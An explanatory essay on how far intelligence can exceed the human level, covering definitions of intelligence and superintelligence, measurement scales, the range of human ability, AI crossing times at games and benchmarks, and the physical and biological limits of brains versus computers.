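# How far intelligence can exceed the human level, and what that means for human control of the future

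## What does it mean to be more intelligent than a human?

Superintelligence is intelligence well above the human level. Most writing on it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though an extraterrestrial species could have it too. It raises two questions. The first is whether the most capable humans are close to the limits set by physics and mathematics, or whether all humans fall within a narrow range far below them. The second is what happens to people if the most capable agents are not human, since events might then depend on what those agents want rather than on what people choose. Both questions depend on what "more intelligent than a human" means, but researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even those who share a definition have trouble saying how much more intelligent one agent is than another.

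### Reaching goals, or learning to reach them

The most widely used definition of intelligence, from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and gets signals back, such as a person, an octopus or a program. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they expressed this definition as a formula.

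In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this set-up once someone decides what earns the reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to say "one" every round. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player eventually notices and switches to another guess.

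The score of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it measures success there.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
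- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment carries. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.
- Υ, the sum of all these products, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments must be weighted somehow, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this rule. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

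Legg and Hutter apply the formula to a few agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly in one fairly complex environment but fails nearly everywhere else, so its score is very low. A simple learner that only keeps a table of which actions have worked does better than random choice in almost every environment, and it scores higher than Deep Blue overall. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

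Legg and Hutter admit that the formula can't be used to measure intelligence in practice, because no algorithm computes K and so nobody can compute Υ. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure program length. They expect this effect to be small for highly capable agents, but they have no clean way to remove it. They also don't know where people fall on the scale. Much of the human brain is devoted to the human senses, and they leave open that some learning algorithms might compare well with a person.

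The main rival view comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) divides Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, which they distilled from about seventy others, into two parts. Achieving goals is skill, while coping with a wide range of environments is the ability to acquire skill, and Chollet counts only the second as intelligence. Developers can give a machine skill without this ability by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice data. His example is a big lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one already stored. With enough stored situations, it will play any video game well but gain no ability to handle anything else. We rightly infer general ability when a person plays strong chess, because the player had to learn it with the same mind that learns everything else, but we can't infer it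 from the play of a machine that acquired the skill another way.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated scope of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what the system has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a recent benchmark in the series Chollet began, reduces this efficiency to a count of actions. A system enters a game-like environment it has never seen, and the number of actions it needs to solve the environment is compared with the number people need. The count reflects how much the system has to explore, but not how much computing it does between actions.

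Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. They argue that no one would call a rat with human-level problem-solving more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But their score does favour fast learners, since an agent that takes long to work out an environment misses reward in the meantime. The two camps are therefore closer on learning from data than the slogans suggest. They differ more over scope. Chollet denies that a single absolute scale for all minds makes sense, and wants to measure machines against human tasks because those are the ones people can assess.

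Each view has a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, finds that performance-based definitions risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and that Chollet's risks measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. That seems about right. When the issue is who gets their way, performance comes first, because a machine that needed a huge amount of data to acquire its skill still wins. Learning efficiency matters most when the situation is new to everyone, as it often would be in a contest over the long-run future. Chollet himself sees no prior reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and he accepts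 that a system with greater powers of generalization, or a wider scope, would be more intelligent than humans.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, gives the most explicit definitions of the stages above today's systems. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), or human-level AI, to mean a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models lack this breadth but are already superhuman at many things, so the first AGI would be too.

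Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform people across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, so a system that excels in only one field, such as the Go program AlphaGo, does not qualify. The comparison is with organised groups rather than individuals. Genewein and colleagues require ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster or better. If there were 20,000 experts, a system ten times faster would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

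Fixing the tools at 2010 keeps the bar from rising as better tools improve human performance. Without a fixed date, people could, in the extreme, always match a superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the task. A machine at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall between the two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a lower bar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition requires only that an intellect greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and doesn't mention ten-year projects by whole research fields.

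In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Bostrom also distinguished ways of being superintelligent, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A program with the abilities of a good engineer, running a thousand times faster than a person, would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem nearly frozen to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is strongest on work that splits into parts.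 For example, an institute staffed by a million copies of one AI researcher would have an advantage over any human institute. Genewein and colleagues note that digital systems can be copied with their memories intact and can pool what each copy learns.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, even if it is no faster than they are. Chollet notes, for example, that people are excellent at packing shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively helpless in four. A mind that handled ten dimensions as easily as people handle a jigsaw, and had a similar advantage in most other kinds of thinking, would be superior in quality. A system could meet Genewein and colleagues' bar without this kind of superiority, through sheer numbers and speed.

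### The problem of scale

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence and could rank all agents by it, the ranking would not show how far apart they are. If A ranks above B, A could be slightly more intelligent or vastly more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this problem gets far less attention than the disagreement over definitions, and illustrates it with chess.

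Researchers use Elo ratings, which were developed for chess players, to rate game-playing AI too. The ratings are based on a simpler quantity, playing strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, with constants chosen to fit an older rating system. With the usual constants, a gap of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1. Because the scale is logarithmic, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, so a gap of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1.

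Now imagine a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every decade.

| Decades | Elo lead | Expected odds | Expected share of the points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The progress is linear when measured in Elo and exponential when measured in odds. It slows almost to a stop when measured in share of points, with a gain of 41 percentage points in the first decade, 8 in the second and less than 1 in the third. All three measures describe the same games. Ord objects to papers that report chess programs as improving "only" linearly, when they could equally have reported exponential growth.

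He thinks the time horizon published by the research organisation METR is easy to misread in a related way. It measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but such a system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Whether the gap between the least and most able humans is small compared with the gap between humans and what is possible depends on the unit of measurement, because changing the unit can widen one gap and narrow the other. Some units have a clear meaning, such as the odds of beating a particular opponent, the hours a job takes, or the number of experts needed to match a result. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence uses this kind of unit, which is much of its appeal. But these units measure differences on particular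 tasks, and there is no agreed way to convert those differences into a general amount of intelligence.

### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Some critics think intelligence can't be ranked at all. Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, not a single quantity like loudness. He asks readers to try ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people. Kelly expects machines to exceed us in some respects too, but he doesn't expect any one of them to do better at everything we do, because engineering involves trade-offs.

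In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the objection. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to reach many goals in many environments, but deny that anyone can combine the results into a single score without being arbitrary. Doing so requires dividing the possible tasks into types and giving each type a weight, and for any choice of types and weights, an equally plausible choice would give the same system a quite different score. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others in combinations no human shows. Neither a high IQ test score nor a ridiculous blunder therefore proves much about a machine's wider abilities.

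This argument works against the single ladder, and it also counts against Legg and Hutter's formula, since weighting by simplicity is one choice among many. But "more intelligent than a human" can still be meaningful, because an agent that does better than another on every task scores higher under any set of positive weights. The crude learner does better than the random agent in almost every environment, so the choice of weights hardly affects which one ranks higher. Likewise, an agent that did better than humans on every task that matters would be more intelligent than humans under any sensible weighting.

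Whether such an agent will exist is a question of fact. The critics Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some areas of strength for as long as their architecture differs from that of machines. Kelly points out that after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But he also grants that machines *as a class* beat individual human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, which answers his point, because an employer replacing labourers has never needed one machine that does everything. Genewein and colleagues likewise allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, which could include specialists.

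We lack the vocabulary for the mixed cases of strange intelligence, such as a system that plans, persuades and does science better than any human team but misjudges a cluttered kitchen. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rightly decline to give a single verdict on whether such a system is more intelligent than a person. It would still have the advantage in a contest that depended on planning, persuasion and science.

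## Is the range of human ability narrow?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Albert Einstein all near the left end. The gap between the two humans is tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and the chimpanzee, and the line continues to the right past Einstein. He calls the ordinary picture, in which the line runs from a very slow person to Einstein, parochial. He reasons that both humans have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, with at most minor genetic differences in tuning. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

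Bostrom repeated the idea in a TED talk and used it to forecast AI progress. The Future of Life Institute's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are* quotes the forecast. He predicted that developers would reach chimpanzee-level AI after many years of hard work, and the level of the village idiot after many more. AI would then surpass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later", because progress would not stop at the human level.

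The line in the drawing has no units, so it can stand for three different claims:

- **Performance:** the least and most able humans differ little in what they can do, compared with the distance down to other animals or up to what is possible.
- **Design:** their brains differ little in how they are built.
- **Effort:** once developers have a machine as capable as the least able humans, it takes little further work to get past the most able.

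Hardly anyone disputes the design claim. Bostrom's forecast depends on the effort claim. How far intelligence can exceed the human level depends on the upward half of the performance claim. The similarity of human brains has no bearing on that half, because that similarity concerns only how close people are to one another.

Yudkowsky has other reasons for extending the line far to the right. Human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over how to share the meat, not for research, and people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, but nobody can work that efficiently. These points make it plausible that a mind built for science would be better at it than Einstein, but they don't show by how much. Yudkowsky fills the far end of his line with minds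 from science fiction, and he concedes that this is generalizing from fictional evidence.

### From similar brains to similar ability

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the effort claim does not follow from the design claim. Even if the slowest and the sharpest humans have almost the same brain, it may take a lot of work to get a machine from one level to the other. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can drive at a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A man who is building his own car sees this and concludes that once his car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon match the fastest ones. He is wrong, because a slow rocket car already has the engineering to go fast and only needs an afternoon's work to fix its broken fuel tank. His own car may need two centuries of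 engineering to reach the same speed.

In the same way, the smartest humans may just have better copies of the design other people have, rather than a better design. Grace's extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to overtake living people. A reader objected that a dead brain has no electrical activity, which is the difference that matters most. Grace agreed, and replied that slow and quick brains must also differ in important ways that their structure doesn't reveal.

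Grace's argument also has an evolutionary part. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them. If many of them affect thinking, the number that people carry settles at the level where the two processes balance. That level depends on the mutation rate, on how strongly selection favours intelligence, and on how much harm an average mutation does, but not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. We should therefore expect people to vary a good deal whether intelligence is easy or hard to improve, so the variation we see is little evidence either way. Grace does allow that it would be informative if the harm from a single mutation tended to match the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

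I. J. Good's successors could still hope that computers will quickly become better copies of a design that already works. Grace thought this unlikely, though her argument here seems to me the weakest part of her case. She argued that developers' best AI is by definition the best they have managed to design, and that it would be strange if they had a good design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it.

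Developers can often make a program much more capable by giving it more computing power and training, so a good design may exist for some time before anyone gives it enough of both to reach its full ability.

Grace defeats only an inference to the effort claim, which could still be true for other reasons. If lower ability comes mostly from faults, as her account suggests, then the most able people show roughly what the human design can do when little has gone wrong, but they are no guide to what a different design could do. In the discussion under her post, Grace accepted that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, but she didn't see how the similarity of human brains supported that.

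Nobody has a satisfactory account of what the faults are. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) finds that general impairments, such as poorer connections or less efficient neurons, are a bad fit because they should make a person worse at nearly everything, yet some people are brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. Separate faults in separate parts of the brain would fit that pattern better, but the post finds no hypothesis that explains it.

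### How widely performance varies

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that people differ a great deal in performance. For most tasks the human range starts at zero, since some people can't do the task at all. Performance also varies widely at the top, among people already good enough to enter a field. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Physical ability varies widely too, even though human bodies share a common design. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

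AI Impacts concludes that the human range looks large relative to the space below it, but has doubts about how common such large multiples are and how far they reflect general ability rather than training or character. The size of the multiple also depends on whether we measure output or ability. If a research result takes five successive steps, and one scientist is 1.6 times as good as another at each, her output will be about ten times his.

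A more popular argument for a wide range, that Einstein discovered general relativity and the average person never could have, is circular because the task was chosen for being one that only the very best humans could do. The average person would fail at it however small the difference in ability was. If everyone's highest jump were between 100 and 101 centimetres, a bar at 100.9 centimetres would still separate the champions from nearly everyone else. Ordinary conversation is no fairer a test, because almost all adults pass and all chimpanzees fail, which makes human abilities look much the same.

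Barnett (2019), in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, thinks the two sides are partly talking about different things. Humans vary widely in competence, meaning what they can do now, but much less in their ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen would beat almost anyone at chess while blindfolded, but he has practised for hours a day since he was five, so the fair comparison is with people who have practised as much. A mouse couldn't learn chess at all, and no human could learn to play it in ninety dimensions. When someone can't learn calculus despite real effort, Barnett accepts Grace's explanation that a part is broken.

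The history of reading gives this view some support. Barnett cites the educator Sal Khan, who says that about 15% of people in Western Europe could read four centuries ago, and imagines a clergyman of the time guessing that perhaps 20 or 30% could learn. Nearly everyone can read now. But Barnett has no measurements of how fast people learn when their background and motivation are equal, and his claim that nobody learns far better than everyone else is an impression. If it is right, the wide range in competence is compatible with a narrow range in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

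In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander takes seriously the opposite possibility, that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are huge. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range.

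Alexander looks for a real measure to put in its place, but the result depends on whether he compares ratios or differences. The encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is the larger ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is the larger difference (five units against two). Raw brain size does not settle the question either. Among 46 men in one sample, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. Alexander also says that brain size is a very weak proxy for intelligence.

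Even if his zoological IQ were accurate, it would count only against the part of the performance claim that concerns levels below the human range. A scale that puts chimpanzees at 20 and Einstein at 200 could also include a machine at 20,000. AI Impacts likewise compares the human range only with lower levels of ability, and explicitly leaves aside how far above it ability could extend.

### How long machines take to cross the human range

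The effort claim is easier to test, because machines have already gone from beginner to champion level at several tasks. If the claim holds generally, they should have done so quickly.

Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The period starts in 1957 with a program rated around 800, the level of a human beginner, although AI Impacts could not trace the source of that rating. It ends in 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902 and passed the best human rating. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall.

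AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were already better than beginners by 1987, and puts the end of the crossing in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) estimates that the crossing took about 38 years, and at least 33. Its end date of 1994 is early, because the program Chinook took the title that year without beating the champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

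AI took about 21 years to cross the range of human ability in the video game StarCraft, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). That estimate counts up to AI's win over a strong professional, not the best player in the world.

Image recognition went much faster. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five volunteers, all members of AI Impacts or their friends, got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The better of two trained annotators got about 95%. One program passed the volunteers' median in 2012, and another passed the annotator in 2015. That took three years, but the gap in skill between the volunteers and the annotator is much smaller than the gap between a chess beginner and a world champion. Nobody trains for years to win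 at labelling pictures, so we don't know how well the most talented people could do.

| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to top human level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 4 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21 (strong professional) |
| Image recognition | over 14 | 3 (trained annotator) |

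If the effort claim is right, the values in the last column should be much smaller than those in the column before it. This is true only for image recognition. Even a small part of the human range can take a long time to cross. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* finds that programs that diagnose this eye disease started just below expert level and still took around ten years to reach it.

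Games may be a special case, though. Alexander suggests that brains built for swinging through trees can play chess only by a laborious workaround, like a child whose powerful computer runs only *Minecraft* and who builds a calculator out of the game's blocks. The worst human players would then be close to the worst possible, and a program would enter the human range almost as soon as it could play at all. The zeros in the table fit this explanation. But it should not apply to driving, which uses the vision and movement that brains are built for, and in 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers.

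He also considers whether machines only seem to linger at the human level because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, but he finds it surprising that the average would land within the human range so often. A good answer from one of his readers is that people only stage contests between humans and machines where both have a chance, so nobody times a person against a spreadsheet. Tasks where machines crossed the human range at once, or have not yet reached it, are therefore likely to be missing from any such list.

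Progress was much faster on ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark in Chollet's series, than in the board games. Each puzzle requires the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The average human test-taker scored 60%, while the best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 72.9% in February 2026. This shows that machines can pass the average person within months of scoring almost nothing. Because the average is the only human score here, the figures don't show how long machines take to get from the level of the weakest human solvers to that of the strongest.

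Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. A handful of programmers with the computers of 1957 might need decades for work that a rich industry now does in months, so some of the difference between chess and ARC-AGI-2 may come from how much money and computing power developers spent. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times are a weaker guide if future progress comes differently, such as through recursive self-improvement.

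The slow crossings of the human range refute the effort claim as a general rule, since human brains were just as similar during the 49 years that chess programs spent among human players. Slow crossings aren't a general rule either, because some methods, on some tasks, take machines through much of the human range in a few years or less. The speed matters in practice because a slow crossing gives people years of living with machines that are useful but no better than humans.

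How quickly machines cross the human range doesn't show how far they could surpass the best humans. They crossed it quickly in image recognition, but the program that passed the annotator was already right more than 95% of the time, which left less than five percentage points for improvement on that test. They crossed it slowly in draughts, where there was also little room for improvement. By 2007, researchers had worked out how either side can force a draw from the opening position, so no player, however intelligent, can be sure of winning. Chess took even longer, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit on how well a machine could play it.

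## How far is the human brain from what physics allows?

The human brain is a physical machine, so we can compare its hardware with other machines and with the limits that physics sets for all of them. It runs on about 20 watts and has around 100 billion neurons, connected by 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and a neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second on average, whereas a computer chip goes through more than a billion steps a second. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross the brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so a signal could cross a computer 300 kilometres long as quickly as it crosses a brain.

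Brains can't easily get bigger either. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the adult brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, though it is only 2% of the body's weight. Biologists disagree about which of these limits matters more. Neither limit applies to data centres, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second, where one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second are enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He mainly estimates this by counting the signals that cross synapses. If 10¹⁴ signals cross each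 second, and each takes between 1 and 100 FLOPs to imitate, the total is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second. That is the middle of the range he finds plausible, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

These numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus, and scaling up from models of the retina gave him estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations a second. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had their wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions. The estimate is also of how much computation would be enough to match the brain, and a better method might need far less. But if it is roughly right, machines already have enough computing power. In 2020 a graphics chip costing about $10,000 already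 did 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10¹⁷.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) measured the brain's output, as seen in behaviour, in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. In one record attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the solver studied the cube for 5.5 seconds beforehand. Identifying its arrangement among 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possibilities takes 65 bits, so the rate was about 12 bits a second. The rates for memory champions, professional *StarCraft* players and people in reaction-time experiments are all between about 5 and 18. Reading, speech and object recognition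 have higher rates, roughly 30 to 50, so the figure of about 10 is accurate only to within a factor of five.

People act on about one in every hundred million bits that their senses take in. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion.

The figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses, but not how hard they press it (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in a New York Times report (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included unconscious control of the body. He is right, but that control has little to do with how fast people can decide, learn or explain something.

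A more serious limitation for judging intelligence is that the figure measures how fast people choose, not how well. A chess champion and a beginner each pick one of about thirty legal moves, so both produce about five bits per move.

The figure does suggest that the brain's hardware could support a different kind of mind. A single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, so people aren't slow for lack of neurons. Zheng and Meister think they are slow largely because they do one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, and a guest at a party can follow only one conversation, though following many would be more useful. Yet a realistic model of a decision-making circuit needs only 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains.

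They found no convincing explanation for the bottleneck. Their best guess is that nervous systems first evolved to steer one body through one place, and that thought inherited the same way of handling one thing at a time. If so, a mind with comparable parts arranged differently might follow thousands of lines of thought at once. But nobody has shown that such a mind could combine them into one good decision, which may be the hard part.

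### The room left inside biology

Human genes probably also fall short of the best they could produce. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argued that more than half of the variation in measured intelligence among people who grow up in good conditions is genetic. Unpublished results suggested to him that about 10,000 moderately rare variants produce most of this genetic variation. Most of these variants are harmful, and each lowers the score by a small amount that is mostly independent of the others. This resembles Grace's account, in which lower ability comes mostly from accumulated faults. If it is correct, everyone alive carries many of the harmful variants, and a person with none of them would be far outside the human range.

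Suppose 10,000 sites in the genome each have a harmful version with a frequency of 10%. People have two copies of every site, so the average person carries 2,000 harmful copies. The standard deviation, or how much people typically differ from the average, is about 42 copies. Someone with no harmful copies would therefore be about 47 standard deviations better than average. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so that would be about 700 points above average, or somewhat less, since genes don't account for all of the variation. If the frequency is 1% instead, the lead falls to 14 standard deviations, or about 210 points. For comparison, Hsu cites a 1952 study of 64 eminent scientists whose median scores were about 4 standard deviations above average.

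Height shows why such totals shouldn't be taken literally. Hsu reports a similar number of variants for height, and the same calculation with a 10% frequency would produce people about five metres tall, too heavy for a human skeleton to support. Effects that add up within the normal range may stop doing so beyond it, and a variant that lowers test scores may do something useful elsewhere in the body. An IQ of 800 has no clear meaning anyway, since the scale only ranks people against other people. Upbringing also matters, since raw test scores rose by as much as 30 points over about a century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Still, breeders have pushed some crops and animals well outside the range of their ancestors, so the argument makes it likely that the best possible human genome would beat any existing one, by an unknown margin.

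In practice, selection would yield far smaller gains. Embryos from the same couple differ in their genetic potential by a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing it would therefore gain about 11.5 points if a genetic test could predict intelligence perfectly. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives an upper limit of 9 points for tests based on common variants. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected the effects over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic. They thought very large changes would become possible if scientists could make human eggs and sperm from stem cells and so breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory. The resulting brains would still be limited by slow cells and the energy they get from food.

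### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. The first is the speed of input and output. A book of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits by the typist's measure, so a person who reads at 28 to 45 bits a second needs three to five hours to read it, while a current language model takes in several books in seconds. The second is the speed of thinking. Developers can run a program's steps faster or run more of them in parallel, but they can't do either with a brain.

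Memory is the third. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information day and night for 100 years at the rate of a memory champion would take in less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Today's AI systems have memorized large parts of the internet, and a program's working memory can also be far larger than a person's.

The other three advantages exist because a program is not tied to one machine. It can move to a faster computer or run across several. Its owners can copy it with everything it has learned, or pause it, store it and start it again years later. A surgeon's skill takes decades to acquire and is lost when the surgeon dies, but a program would need to acquire it only once. Copies can also share what they learn faster than people can. Human experts have to put their knowledge into words, which listeners take in at about 13 bits a second. Copies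 of one program can pass on complete records of their experience, or even combine the changes that learning has made to their internal settings. Genewein and colleagues caution that a learner can gain less from a record of someone else's actions than from acting for itself.

Brains still have some advantages. Analogue computation, in which physical quantities vary smoothly instead of switching between 0 and 1, could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from communicating through a narrow channel, because it forces them to build compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can send and receive far more data may never need to build such models. On this view, the limit of ten bits a second is part of the reason people are intelligent. Training on human writing seems to give machines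 some of these human abstractions, but it isn't clear that this is enough.

### Adding up the room for growth

The most explicit attempt to estimate how much machines can still improve is *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Halving the number of operations that software needs for the same result is therefore equivalent to doubling the number of chips. The note gives the remaining room for improvement in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and sets aside laws, costs and other human obstacles.

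Forethought begins the software step by assuming that a human lifetime of learning uses 10²⁴ FLOPs and that training GPT-6 would use 10²⁹. GPT-6 was hypothetical in March 2025, so its figure is extrapolated from earlier models. If one operation is equally useful in both cases, the model's learning would have to become 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) more efficient to match a person's.

The brain is not the limit, however. People spend little of their lives in focused study, learn much of what they know from poor material, and have to coordinate through language. Evolution also found the brain's methods by blind search, under biological constraints that software doesn't face. Forethought uses an estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that these factors add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

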